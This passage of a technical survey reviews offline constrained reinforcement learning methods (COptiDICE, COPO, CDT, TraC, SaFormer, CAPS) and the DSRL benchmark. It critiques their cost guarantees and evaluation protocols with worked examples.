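COptiDICE uses CoinDICE's adversarial reweighting of the data to estimate an upper bound on cost, but loses CoinDICE's guarantee. CoinDICE recomputes the weights w for every reweighting, so the result always describes the policy being evaluated. COptiDICE holds w fixed, which avoids a nested optimization. But its flow condition sums over actions, so the reweighted records describe some valid policy, not necessarily the intended one. COptiDICE also chooses w by searching over the same records it uses to estimate cost, so the estimate can be too low for the policy it selects, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

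Finally, ε is a tuning parameter. In their tests on small random problems, Lee and colleagues set it to 0.1/N for N trajectories of up to 50 steps. By CoinDICE's formula, this corresponds to 25% confidence if only whole trajectories count as independent, and to 97% if all 50 transitions in a full-length trajectory do. The bound therefore provides a useful margin against error but doesn't guarantee that the policy meets the cost limit.

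CoinDICE's guarantee is weaker for realistic sample sizes because its finite-sample theorem adds a correction to the interval and requires a much larger ξ. With 10,000 records, 95% confidence requires a ξ of about 450 even for the simplest function classes, leaving out one unspecified constant. Dai and colleagues tested the asymptotic version instead. Over 200 random datasets per setting, its intervals were narrower than those from importance sampling and closer to the intended coverage on a two-armed bandit and two grid worlds. Coverage was worse on a simulated robot arm, where the method used a neural network. For the robot arm, the researchers used the median of many networks trained on the recorded data as the true value, so the test could not detect an error that all the networks shared.

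Neither radius helps with a hazard that is absent from the data. If none of the 100 records has a cost, every reweighting of them also has zero cost, however large ε is. A hazard that occurs 2% of the time would be absent from 100 independent records 13% of the time. With no occurrences in 100 records, the binomial upper limit on the hazard's frequency at 95% confidence is 3%, which gives an expected cost of up to 2.7 if each occurrence costs 90. Avoiding unrecorded actions doesn't help if the missing hazard follows a recorded action.

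### The plain estimate and the upper bound in tests

Lee and colleagues compared the two versions of their algorithm on 10,000 random problems with 50 states and four actions. The cost limit was an average of 0.1 per step, and one action in every state had zero cost, so some policy always met the limit. The datasets held between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. For comparison, they also used linear programming to solve a model estimated from the data, and adapted baseline bootstrapping to a cost limit.

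When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, using the estimated model led to severe violations on small datasets because the solver exploited poorly recorded actions. Plain COptiDICE and baseline bootstrapping did better, and COptiDICE with the upper bound did better still. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit, and it earned less reward on the smallest datasets as a result. The same pattern held for budgets from 0.08 to 0.12 and for mixed datasets in which one policy supplied 80% of the trajectories and the other 20%. Lee and colleagues plot these costs as averages over all 10,000 problems, so the plots don't show how often a single learned policy exceeds the budget.

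A further test restricted the behaviour policy to one, two or three of the four actions. Because solving the reduced problem limits the possible improvement, no method could improve on the data with one action per state, and the room for improvement grew with each action added.

The second set of tests used a cart with a pole and three simulated walking robots. Each step that broke a safety rule had a cost of 1, and the limit on the average cost was 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the task. Checkpoints of constrained agents trained online supplied 1,000 or 5,000 episodes per task, 80% of which met the limit. Behaviour cloning generally met the limit but earned little reward. Plain COptiDICE earned more but frequently exceeded the limit. Adding the upper bound made violations less common, and the method still earned much more than cloning. On one robot, lowering the share of safe episodes to 50%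 and then to 20% raised the cost for every method, and plain COptiDICE violated the limit severely. The advantage of the upper bound did not always carry over to other data. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) lists an average cost of 2.55 times the limit for COptiDICE on eight robot tasks.

### Optimizing first and projecting afterwards

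Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, handle reward and cost in two stages. Their algorithm, COPO, first finds a policy that maximizes reward with no cost limit and estimates its visitation frequencies d_R. It then solves

minimize D(d_π, d_R) subject to average cost ≤ budget,

where the user chooses the distance D. Any offline algorithm can supply the first stage. But the nearest policy within budget is not always the best one. Suppose the reward-optimal action breaks the limit, and two harmless alternatives earn 9 and 1. Total variation distance treats the two as equally far from the original policy, so the projection has no reason to prefer the first.

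Polosky and colleagues replace the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound derived from CoinDICE and give a finite-sample version. This is a stronger claim than Lee and colleagues make for COptiDICE, but it has gaps. The bound applies to a weighted sum of the policy's cost and its distance from d_R, so it limits cost only indirectly. Its error probability accounts for the search over density ratios and multipliers but not for the search over policies. The derivation also averages over samples from d_R, but the algorithm must usually estimate d_R from data collected by other policies.

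### From weights to a policy

COptiDICE produces weights, and a robot needs a policy. With finitely many states and actions, normalizing is enough:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a)w(s, a) / Σ_a′ μ(s, a′)w(s, a′).

With continuous actions this is impractical, so Lee and colleagues use weighted behaviour cloning. They train a network to maximize the average of w(s, a) log π(a | s) over the records. A record with weight 2.5 counts as two and a half copies, and a record with weight 0 is ignored. If every recorded action in a state has weight 0, the network gets no training signal from that state. For the robot tasks, they therefore chose an f that gives actions with negative advantage a small but nonzero weight, exp(e/α).

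Ko and colleagues prove that this step can fail even when the weights are good. In their example, the learner must choose between two policies in a one-step problem with two equally likely contexts, A and B. The dataset has n records, spread evenly on average over four context-action pairs.

| Context and action | Reward | Learned weight | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, action 0 | 0 | 2 − 1/n | 1/8 | 7/8 |
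| A, action 1 | 0 | 1/n | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| B, action 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6/7 |
| B, action 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/7 |

Normalizing the weights gives a policy that always takes action 1 in context B and is therefore optimal. Cloning must choose one of two policies to fit both contexts. The weights in A favour the bad policy and those in B favour the good one, and these effects almost cancel. With exact averages, the good policy scores higher by ln 7/(2n). With n actual records, cloning picks the bad policy whenever action 0 in A turns up more often than action 1 in B. These two events are equally likely, so cloning picks the bad policy with probability at least 1/4 for every n, and close to 1/2 when n is large. The bad policy earns 1/14 instead of 1/2. More data doesn't help, because in this construction the weights approach an exact tie as n grows.

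The example depends on limiting the learner to two fixed policies. A learner that could fit each context separately would take action 1 in B. A neural network is far more flexible, but it too must share its parameters among many states.

COptiDICE can miss a constraint violation in the same example. If action 0 in context B also has a cost of 1, the plain cost estimate is 0 because the action's weight is 0, and the upper bound is 0 for every ε. The bad policy's true cost is ½ × 6/7, or about 0.43. COptiDICE checks the cost of its weights, not the cost of the cloned network, so a developer has to evaluate the network separately, for instance with FQE.

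Ko and colleagues' algorithm, PDOCRL, optimizes the policy directly and stayed within budget on all eight robot tasks. A variant that extracted its policy from weights exceeded the budget on five. The variant also solves a different optimization problem, so extraction may not explain the whole difference. PDOCRL earned almost no reward on the two tasks with a four-legged robot.

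## 2023: What the first shared benchmark showed

Until 2023, papers on offline constrained learning, including those on CPQ and COptiDICE, usually came with their own datasets, so their results were hard to compare. Liu and colleagues then released DSRL, a shared collection of datasets, with implementations of the main algorithms. The full results followed in a 2024 journal version.

### Where the data came from

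DSRL covers 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 of them. In 16 of these, a point robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles under safety constraints. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot must keep to a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies eight tasks with shorter episodes, using a ball, car, drone or ant. Chemingui and colleagues later tested O3SRL on these eight tasks. The remaining nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive, where collisions, speeding and leaving the road add cost.

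To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained constrained algorithms online in each simulator while gradually raising or lowering the budget. They kept the policies fairly random so that the trajectories would vary. They then plotted each trajectory by its total cost and total reward and deleted trajectories from crowded regions, leaving about 75,000.

This thinning gives a learner more varied data, but it also changes how often each outcome appears. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 trajectories and 100 in another 10, for an average of 10. If the filter keeps ten trajectories from each region, the average cost in the data becomes 50. If the two outcomes differ by chance, an evaluator such as FQE would tend to overestimate this policy's cost. Liu and colleagues do not measure this effect.

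The cost-reward plot also shows that in the Bullet and speed-limit tasks, the highest recorded reward rises with cost, so a learner can gain reward by taking risks. Many of the navigation tasks lack this pattern because their layouts are random. When a layout happens to have a clear path from the start to the goal, even a careless policy can produce a trajectory with high reward and no cost.

### How a policy gets its score

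The benchmark reports two numbers:

normalized reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min) and normalized cost = C / b,

where R and C are the policy's average total reward and cost, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest total rewards observed for the task. A normalized cost of at most 1 counts as safe. The budgets are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. For each budget, Liu and colleagues trained with three random seeds and ran each final policy for 20 episodes. The published score is the average over all 180 episodes.

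Averaging over budgets makes the test more lenient than it looks. A method that ignores the budget and always produces a policy with a cost of 17 would have normalized costs of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.425 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40. These average 0.99, so the method would count as safe even though its policy exceeds the strictest budget by 70%.

### The main results

The table gives the journal version's average reward and cost for each method in each simulator. The last column counts the tasks on which a method's average normalized cost was at most 1.

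| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (reward / cost) | Bullet (reward / cost) | MetaDrive (reward / cost) | Tasks within budget, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data (BC-All) | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| Cloning safe trajectories (BC-Safe) | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
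| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |

BC-Safe, the simplest method that accounts for cost, stayed within budget most often. It deletes every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the budget and imitates the rest. CDT, a sequence model that takes the desired reward and the cost budget as inputs, earned more reward but went over budget on 17 tasks.

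The 2023 preprint gives different averages for Safety-Gymnasium: 0.27 / 0.60 for BC-Safe, 0.48 / 1.01 for CDT, 0.36 / 3.15 for CPQ and 0.23 / 1.54 for COptiDICE. These averages cover only 15 of the 21 tasks. The six missing tasks include all four in which a point robot or car drives in circles, where COptiDICE's cost was 5.5 to 8.6 times the budget.

CPQ had the most erratic results. On CarButton1, in which a car must press buttons, it earned the highest reward of any method, 0.42, at a cost of 9.66 times the budget. The highest total cost of any recorded trajectory for that task is 250. If CPQ's policies had a total cost of 250 at every budget, their normalized cost would have averaged only 7.3, so for at least one budget their average cost must have been higher than that of any trajectory in the data. In MetaDrive, CPQ had almost no cost, but its reward was below the lowest total reward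 observed.

### Too reckless or too cautious

Liu and colleagues attribute these swings to errors in the cost critic. If the critic underestimates cost, the penalty for exceeding the cost limit almost disappears and the policy becomes unsafe. If it overestimates cost, the policy gives up reward to avoid costs it would not incur.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the paper does not compare the critics' predictions with the costs the policies incurred. COptiDICE, which estimates cost by reweighting the records instead of using a cost critic, also exceeded the budget on 30 tasks. Episode length may contribute too. The circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet have nearly identical definitions, but many methods stayed within budget only in Bullet. Liu and colleagues suggest that its shorter episodes make training easier. Even BC-Safe, which incurred 0.84 times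 the budget on the Bullet car task, incurred 1.38 and 3.38 times the budget on the two Safety-Gymnasium versions.

The researchers also tested the methods on altered datasets. When they removed trajectories at random densities, most methods became less safe as the data shrank. BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ were noticeably affected, but CDT hardly changed. Removing only the higher-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the range left a "tempting" dataset, in which high reward came mostly with high cost. In the Bullet tasks, this dataset usually led to policies with higher cost. Removing the higher-reward trajectories from the high-cost half tended to make policies safer.

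In the last test, the researchers added outliers by relabelling 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, as a faulty sensor might. In Safety-Gymnasium, CPQ lost much of its reward and its cost rose sharply. Such errors are a particular hazard for any method that relies on cost labels, because a mislabelled crash looks like the best trajectory in the dataset.

### Choosing whole trajectories or joining pieces

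BC-Safe imitates trajectories whose total cost is already recorded, so it doesn't need to estimate future cost. But it can't stitch together the good parts of different trajectories, even when they pass through the same state.

| | First half (reward / cost) | Second half (reward / cost) | Total (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 5 / 12 | 8 / 1 | 13 / 13 |
| Trajectory B | 4 / 1 | 9 / 14 | 13 / 15 |
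| First half of B, then second half of A | 4 / 1 | 8 / 1 | 12 / 2 |

BC-Safe discards both trajectories. A critic can find the combination in the last row because the Bellman equation carries the value of A's second half back to the shared state, and from there to B's first half. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the main advantage of value-based methods over sequence models, which imitate sequences in the dataset.

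*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline learning to scheduling, points out that stitching requires trajectories that reach the same state, or states that the learned encoder represents similarly, and data that contain the better action there. Relying on similar representations is risky when cost matters. If an encoder treats a car entering a bend at 30 km/h and one entering at 50 km/h as the same, stitching may join a fast approach to a turn that was safe only for the slow car. Nobody has run the combined trajectory, so its cost can only be predicted.

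Selecting whole trajectories carries a different risk in tasks with random layouts. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 on easy layouts and 60 on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. With a budget of 20, BC-Safe keeps only the trajectories from easy layouts. The imitating policy is therefore trained on no hard layouts and may do no better on them than the original policy, whose average cost across both kinds was 30.

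In *GAS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to add stitching to a model that takes reward and cost targets as inputs. They compute reward and cost totals over segments of many lengths, not only to the end of a trajectory, and use these to estimate the best reward available within a given cost. On 12 DSRL tasks with budgets of 10% to 30% of the highest recorded cost, their method's average cost was within budget on every task, while CDT's was over budget on eight. On the eight Bullet tasks, the two methods earned almost the same reward. The method also changes the network and the mix of training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from stitching.

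### Learning from bad trajectories as well

BC-Safe ignores the unsafe trajectories and treats all safe ones alike, regardless of their reward. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2024) introduced TraC, a selection method that uses both the unsafe trajectories and the differences in reward among the safe ones.

TraC first selects a desirable and an undesirable set of trajectories from the dataset. It ranks the trajectories within budget by reward and puts the top x% in the desirable set. The undesirable set contains every trajectory over budget and, in some tasks, the bottom y% of those within budget. Desirable trajectories with more reward get more weight, while all trajectories over budget get the same weight regardless of reward.

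The method then clones the whole dataset to obtain a reference policy π_ref and trains a new policy π, starting from the clone. Each trajectory τ has the score

ψ(τ) = α Σ γ^t log[ π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ],

which is positive if the new policy is, on balance, more likely than the clone to take the recorded actions. The sigmoid function σ(ψ) = 1/(1 + e^−ψ) turns this score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable, and training adjusts π until these probabilities match the labels. The policy itself is therefore the classifier, and TraC needs neither a critic nor a Lagrange multiplier.

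For example, with α = 0.2, a 100-step trajectory and no discounting, ψ starts at 0 because π equals π_ref, and the probability is 0.5. If π becomes 5% more likely than the clone to take each recorded action, ψ rises to 0.98 and the probability to 0.73. The sigmoid also keeps training stable, because the gradient shrinks once the classifier is confident. A method that only minimized the log-probability of bad actions could keep lowering it without limit.

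On the DSRL protocol, TraC's average reward and cost were 0.40 and 0.92 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.61 and 0.55 in Bullet, and 0.53 and 0.55 in MetaDrive. It stayed within budget on 34 of the 38 tasks, three more than BC-Safe, and earned almost three times as much reward as BC-Safe in MetaDrive. The four tasks where it exceeded the budget were the two Safety-Gymnasium circle tasks for the car and the speed-limit tasks for the swimmer and the half-cheetah. On the half-cheetah task, its cost was 2.5 times the budget, compared with 0.54 times for BC-Safe.

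The cloned reference matters for safety. When Gong and colleagues replaced it with a uniform distribution, the average reward in Bullet did not change, but the ant's cost on the circle task rose from 0.98 to 4.73 times the budget. TraC still has the weakness that it labels whole trajectories. If a robot drives well for 180 steps and collides in the last 20, TraC marks all 200 actions as undesirable and relies on other trajectories to learn that the first 180 were harmless.

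### What the averages leave out

An average over only three seeds can hide a large failure, as it did for O3SRL's drone, and this matters because an operator deploys a single policy. The other methods in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* show the same pattern. On the ball's circle task, CPQ's average cost was 1.11 times the budget, but the standard deviation of 1.92 implies two runs with almost no cost and one at about 3.3 times the budget. For CCAC, a method that takes the budget as an input, the figures imply two runs near zero and one at about 30 times the budget.

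The choice of budget also changes which methods look safe. With a single budget of 5, BC-Safe exceeded the limit on seven of the eight Bullet tasks, compared with two under the original protocol. In the GAS experiments, looser budgets made COptiDICE look safer. Its average cost in Bullet was 2.26 times the budget when the limits were 10% to 30% of the highest recorded cost, but 0.50 times when they were 70% to 90%.

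By 2026 the protocols had diverged. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* had kept the original three budgets and three seeds, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set one limit of 10 for every task and met it on 36 of 38. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* used limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. *Certified Safety Curation*, which selects trajectories with a statistical guarantee, used budgets of 20 and 25 and reported confidence intervals over five seeds. Counts of tasks "within budget" therefore can't be compared directly across these papers.

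Baselines with the same name can differ between papers. Liu and colleagues retrained BC-Safe for each budget, whereas *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains it once per dataset and tests that policy at all three budgets. BC-Safe uses the budget to decide which trajectories to keep, so training it only once makes it a different method. *DexDICE* (2026) usefully separates the budget's two roles: it varies the threshold for labelling a trajectory safe from half to one and a half times the official limit, but evaluates every policy against the official limit.

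### Tuning without the simulator

All these scores come from running the finished policy in the simulator. This is a sound way to compare algorithms, but someone with only recorded data can't do it before deployment. Many researchers also use the simulator earlier, to choose settings such as learning rates and penalty weights.

Liu and colleagues openly report that they judged candidate settings at every stage of tuning by running them in the environment. They first tuned each algorithm without a cost limit until it could complete the task, then set a budget of 40 and searched a grid of safety settings, and finally searched the settings specific to each algorithm. They wanted to find each algorithm's best performance, and they note that tuning without the environment is an open research problem. The failures in their table are therefore more convincing than the successes, because CPQ and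 the Lagrangian methods went over budget even with this help. However, Liu and colleagues scored the final policy from each training run instead of the best one seen during training, a rule that *Beyond Hard Constraints* also follows.

An offline user could choose settings with an estimator such as FQE. But FQE has settings of its own, and *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that choosing them normally takes online trials too. The paper proposes TOReL, a procedure that selects settings from the recorded data alone, and tests it with four offline algorithms. A standard online tuning method needed substantial interaction with the environment to match TOReL's choices. These experiments concern reward, however, and a setting chosen for high reward may still break a cost limit. Choosing the setting with the lowest estimated cost risks the optimizer's curse.

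Changing one setting in TraC can push the cost over the limit. Gong and colleagues use different settings in each simulator, including the share of trajectories that count as desirable. On the ant's circle task, they tried four values of η, which sets the balance between desirable and undesirable data. The normalized cost was 0.98 at η = 0.25 and 0.5, rose above the limit to 1.18 at η = 1, and fell to 0.92 at η = 2. Since the cost doesn't rise or fall steadily with η, a user without the simulator would have no simple rule for avoiding the value that breaks the limit.

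## 2023–2026: Policies that take the cost budget as an input

Most of the methods so far need the budget before training starts, so they have to train a new policy whenever the budget changes. This is inconvenient when it changes often. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a crop-spraying drone. Its reward is the area it covers, its cost is the power it uses, and its budget depends on the battery's charge. CDT, the sequence model from the shared benchmark, avoids retraining by taking the budget as an input.

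### Predicting actions from future totals

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built CDT on the Decision Transformer, an earlier method that treats decision-making as sequence prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. For CDT, each step of a recorded trajectory supplies four items:

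1. the reward-to-go R_t, which is the total reward from step t to the end of the episode;
2. the cost-to-go C_t, the total cost over the same steps;
3. the state s_t;
4. the action a_t.

The network learns to predict each action from the items before it, up to 10 steps back. The record already contains the totals, so training needs no critic or Lagrange multiplier.

At deployment the totals are unknown, and the operator enters targets instead. Setting R_1 = 80 and C_1 = 10 requests a reward of 80 at a cost of 10. After each step, the program subtracts what the policy has just received:

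R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t and C_{t+1} = C_t − c_t.

If the first step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the targets fall from 80 and 10 to 78 and 9. The policy therefore needs to observe its reward and cost after every step during deployment. If it accumulates a cost of 12 against a budget of 10, its cost target becomes −2. Recorded costs are never negative, so no training example has a negative cost target, and the network has to extrapolate once the policy exceeds its budget.

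CDT outputs a normal distribution over actions instead of a single action. Training minimizes the average of

−log π(a | o) − ωH(π),

where o is the input sequence, H is the entropy (a measure of randomness) and ω is a fixed weight. The entropy term discourages the policy from becoming too certain. Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three actions that have rewards 1, 2 and 3 and costs 0, 0 and 10, where the data contain only the first two. A deterministic policy that wrongly extrapolates from them always takes the third action, at a cost of 10. A policy that chooses in proportion to reward takes it half the time, at an average cost of 5. Randomness halves the damage here, but a budget of 4 would still be broken.

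### Requests that no trajectory meets

An operator can easily request an impossible pair. If the best recorded trajectory with a cost of 10 earns 60, a policy asked for 80 must miss one of the two targets, and nothing in the training objective gives the cost target priority. Liu and colleagues address this by adding relabelled trajectories to the dataset:

1. Draw a cost target C′ between the lowest and highest total costs in the data.
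2. Draw a reward target R′ above the highest recorded reward at that cost.
3. Find the trajectory τ with the most reward among those that cost at most C′.
4. Copy τ, adding R′ − R(τ) to every reward-to-go and C′ − C(τ) to every cost-to-go.

Suppose the return target is 80, the cost target is 10, and the best trajectory within the cost target earns 60 at a cost of 8. The copy of this trajectory starts with targets of 80 and 10 and ends with 20 and 2 remaining. If a policy later receives the same initial targets and reproduces the trajectory, its remaining targets will match the copy's at every step. The network thus learns to respond to an impossible request by imitating the best trajectory within the cost target.

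### Tests, including budgets outside the data

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five of the Bullet tasks with a budget of 10, averaging over three training runs. They also removed its components one at a time.

| Method | Normalized reward | Cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| CDT without relabelled trajectories | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
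| Decision Transformer plus a cost target | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| BC-Safe | 71.0 | 0.39 |

CDT and BC-Safe stayed within budget on all five tasks, and CDT earned more reward than BC-Safe on each. The result for deterministic actions depends heavily on one task, in which a car runs down a corridor and the cost was 17.5 times the budget. The average on the other four tasks was 1.3 times the budget. When the researchers held the cost target fixed and raised the reward target, CDT's reward levelled off and its cost stayed within the limit. Without the relabelled trajectories, the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit.

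Next, they varied the cost target without retraining. Within the range of recorded costs, the realized cost rose with the target and stayed below it. When the target exceeded the highest recorded cost, the realized cost levelled off. A cloned policy that took the budget as an extra input did worse at these higher targets, where its cost rose sharply on the car's corridor task and its reward fell on others. These unseen budgets were all looser than the recorded costs, but the harder case for safety is a tight budget that almost no recorded trajectory has met.

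A policy does not always need a cost target as input. Liu and colleagues deleted the over-budget trajectories that earned more reward than those at the cost limit, then trained an ordinary Decision Transformer with no cost input. Its average cost on two tasks fell from 3.58 to 0.97 times the budget, with almost no change in reward. The deletion requires a known budget, so the trained policy cannot adjust to a different one later.

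### When luck looks like safety

CDT learns which actions preceded a low cost, but a low cost can be due to chance. Suppose a robot at a junction can take a cautious route or a risky one, and the risky route has a 20% chance of a crash that costs 50. Its expected cost is 10. If the behaviour policy took each route half the time, 100 typical episodes look like this:

| Route | Outcome | Episodes | Reward | Cost |
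|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | No crash | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Risky | No crash | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Risky | Crash | 10 | 10 | 50 |

An operator with a budget of 4 requests a reward of 10 and, to be careful, a cost of 0. Forty episodes match, and the robot took the risky route in all of them, so a network that has learned the data perfectly will always take that route, at an expected cost of 10. If the operator requests only a cost of 0, 90 episodes match and 40 of them are risky, so the policy takes the risky route 44% of the time. Its expected cost is 4.4, which is still over budget. BC-Safe trains on the same 90 episodes and has the same problem.

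*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the general formula for a perfectly trained network:

π(a | s, target) = β(a | s) × Pr(target | s, a) / Pr(target | s).

The formula favours actions that often led to the target, however bad their other outcomes were. The policy at the junction would be the same even if a crash cost 5,000. More data doesn't help, because the network has already learned the right proportions. CDT's relabelling can make the problem worse, because it copies the highest-reward trajectories within budget, and those are the lucky episodes.

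Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer two remedies. One spreads the relabelled copies over several trajectories near the best one. The other divides the plot of cost against reward into cells and deletes trajectories from sparsely filled cells. They tested both by falsely labelling between 0.1% and 2% of one drone task's high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. CDT's cost averaged 0.61 times the budget with the first remedy and 0.76 with the second, compared with 0.58 on clean data. The second remedy failed at 2%, where the cost was 1.32 times the budget. Both remedies assume that lucky trajectories are rare, but they make up 40% of the data at the junction.

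Liu and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, deleting the trajectories whose transitions are least probable under a learned model. At the junction, the least probable transition is the crash, so this filter would delete the trajectories with crashes first and make the risky route look safe.

A theorem in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes when conditioning does work. It assumes that each step follows a deterministic rule except with probability at most ε, and that the behaviour policy achieves the target totals with probability at least α from every starting state. With rewards of at most 1 per step, an episode of H steps then falls short of its reward target by at most

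ε(1/α + 2)H²,

up to a constant. For H = 200, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this is 480, more than the highest possible total of 200. With ε = 0.00001 it is 4.8. The assumption thus excludes most of the luck that causes the problem. The printed bound for cost also has the wrong direction for safety, since it limits how far the realized cost can fall below the target. The proof works with the size of the difference, so the reverse bound should follow in the same way.

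A cost critic is trained by regression, so it averages over outcomes. With enough data, it predicts a cost of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 = 10 for the risky route, even though 80% of runs along that route happen to incur no cost.

### Checking each action against the remaining budget

CDT takes a cost budget as input but does not check whether the chosen action is likely to keep the total cost within it. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds this check. The operator sets the cost limit but no reward target. At each step, the network receives the limit and the remaining budget, samples several plausible rewards-to-go and proposes an action for each. A critic then predicts each action's future cost. SaFormer rejects any action whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget and executes the action with the highest reward-to-go among the rest. If it rejects every action, it samples again.

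The critic learns by regression on recorded costs-to-go, so with a budget of 4 it would reject the risky route at the junction. However, its predictions are based on the episode continuing as it did under the behaviour policies. With repeated sampling, an action whose cost the critic underestimates may also eventually pass.

Zhang and colleagues tested SaFormer on simulated walking robots, with joint torque as the cost. On three datasets with three limits each, the network alone exceeded six of the nine limits, and the full method exceeded none. On the half-cheetah, one trained network per dataset met 11 of 12 limits. Some of these were easy to meet because they were only slightly below the cost of a policy trained without a limit. On one dataset, the limits ranged from 4,490 to 4,526, and a Decision Transformer with no limit had a cost of 4,532.

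The one failure was on a dataset of only 202 trajectories. Zhang and colleagues examined this case further by requesting even lower costs, then let the policy collect 200 new trajectories in the simulator.

| Requested limit | Realized cost, offline training only | Realized cost after new trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 4,046 | 3,656 |
| 3,800 | 4,139 | 3,722 |
| 3,928 | 4,203 | 3,853 |
| 4,257 | 4,234 | 4,203 |
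| 4,493 | 4,412 | 4,360 |

At the limit of 3,928, the 7% overrun understates how far SaFormer fell short. The unconstrained Decision Transformer had a cost of 4,449 on this dataset, so meeting the limit required a reduction of 521, and SaFormer achieved 246. From the loosest limit to the tightest, a drop of 793, the realized cost fell by only 366. The new trajectories closed the gap, but an offline learner can't collect them.

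### Switching between two policies

Constraint-adaptive policy switching, or CAPS, is the method of Chemingui and colleagues. Its networks never receive the budget. An ordinary offline algorithm trains one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost, each with its own critic. At every step, both policies propose an action, and CAPS keeps those that satisfy

cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ b.

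The method chooses between two actions, one from a reward-maximizing policy and one from a cautious policy. If both actions' predicted future costs fit within the remaining budget, it executes the one with the higher predicted reward. If only one fits, it executes that one, and if neither does, it executes the one with the lower predicted cost. For example, suppose the total budget is 10 and the predicted future cost is 5 for the reward-maximizing action and 2 for the cautious one. Both fit when 3 of the budget has been used, but only the cautious action fits when 6 has been used.

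Q_c predicts the total future cost if the cautious policy takes over after the current action, so the test checks whether switching to that policy would still be safe. Chemingui and colleagues also tried separate FQE critics for the two policies, but the result was too cautious, which they suspect was due to estimation error. Another possible reason is that FQE predicts the cost of following the reward-maximizing policy to the end, which is a stricter test even with perfect estimates.

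The paper proves that, with a perfect Q_c, the expected future cost from step t is at most (T − t)ε plus the larger of the remaining budget and the lowest achievable future cost. T is the episode length, and ε is the largest difference in lowest achievable future cost between the states that one action could lead to. In a deterministic environment, ε is zero. With 200 steps left and ε = 0.1, the extra term is 20, twice a budget of 10.

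The junction shows why the extra term is necessary. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot meets three such junctions in a row. At the first, the risky route has a predicted cost of 10, so CAPS accepts it. If the robot doesn't crash, the full budget remains, so CAPS accepts the risky route again at the second junction and, if there is still no crash, at the third. After a crash, CAPS chooses the cautious route, but this can't offset the cost already incurred. The expected cost is therefore 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.64 × 10 = 24.4, even though every prediction was correct. Any method that subtracts only realized costs from its budget, including CDT and SaFormer, can take the same risk repeatedly.

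### Corrections during training

Other methods correct the request during training instead of checking each action. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the budget as a limit rather than an amount to use up. With a budget of 20, training only on trajectories that cost between 18 and 20 would miss one that earns more at a cost of 12. The paper's method, B2R, learns from every trajectory within the budget, the same selection that BC-Safe makes. The paper proves that the best recorded reward in this larger set is at least as high as in the smaller one, which follows because the larger set contains the smaller. The proof does not bound the expected cost of the learned policy, and at the junction the larger set includes all the lucky episodes.

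Cloning results from Liu and colleagues favor the larger set on safety but not on reward. Cloning only trajectories near the limit earned a reward of 79.5 at a cost of 1.14 times the budget, while BC-Safe earned 71.0 at 0.39 times the budget. A cloned policy imitates the average trajectory in its data rather than the best one.

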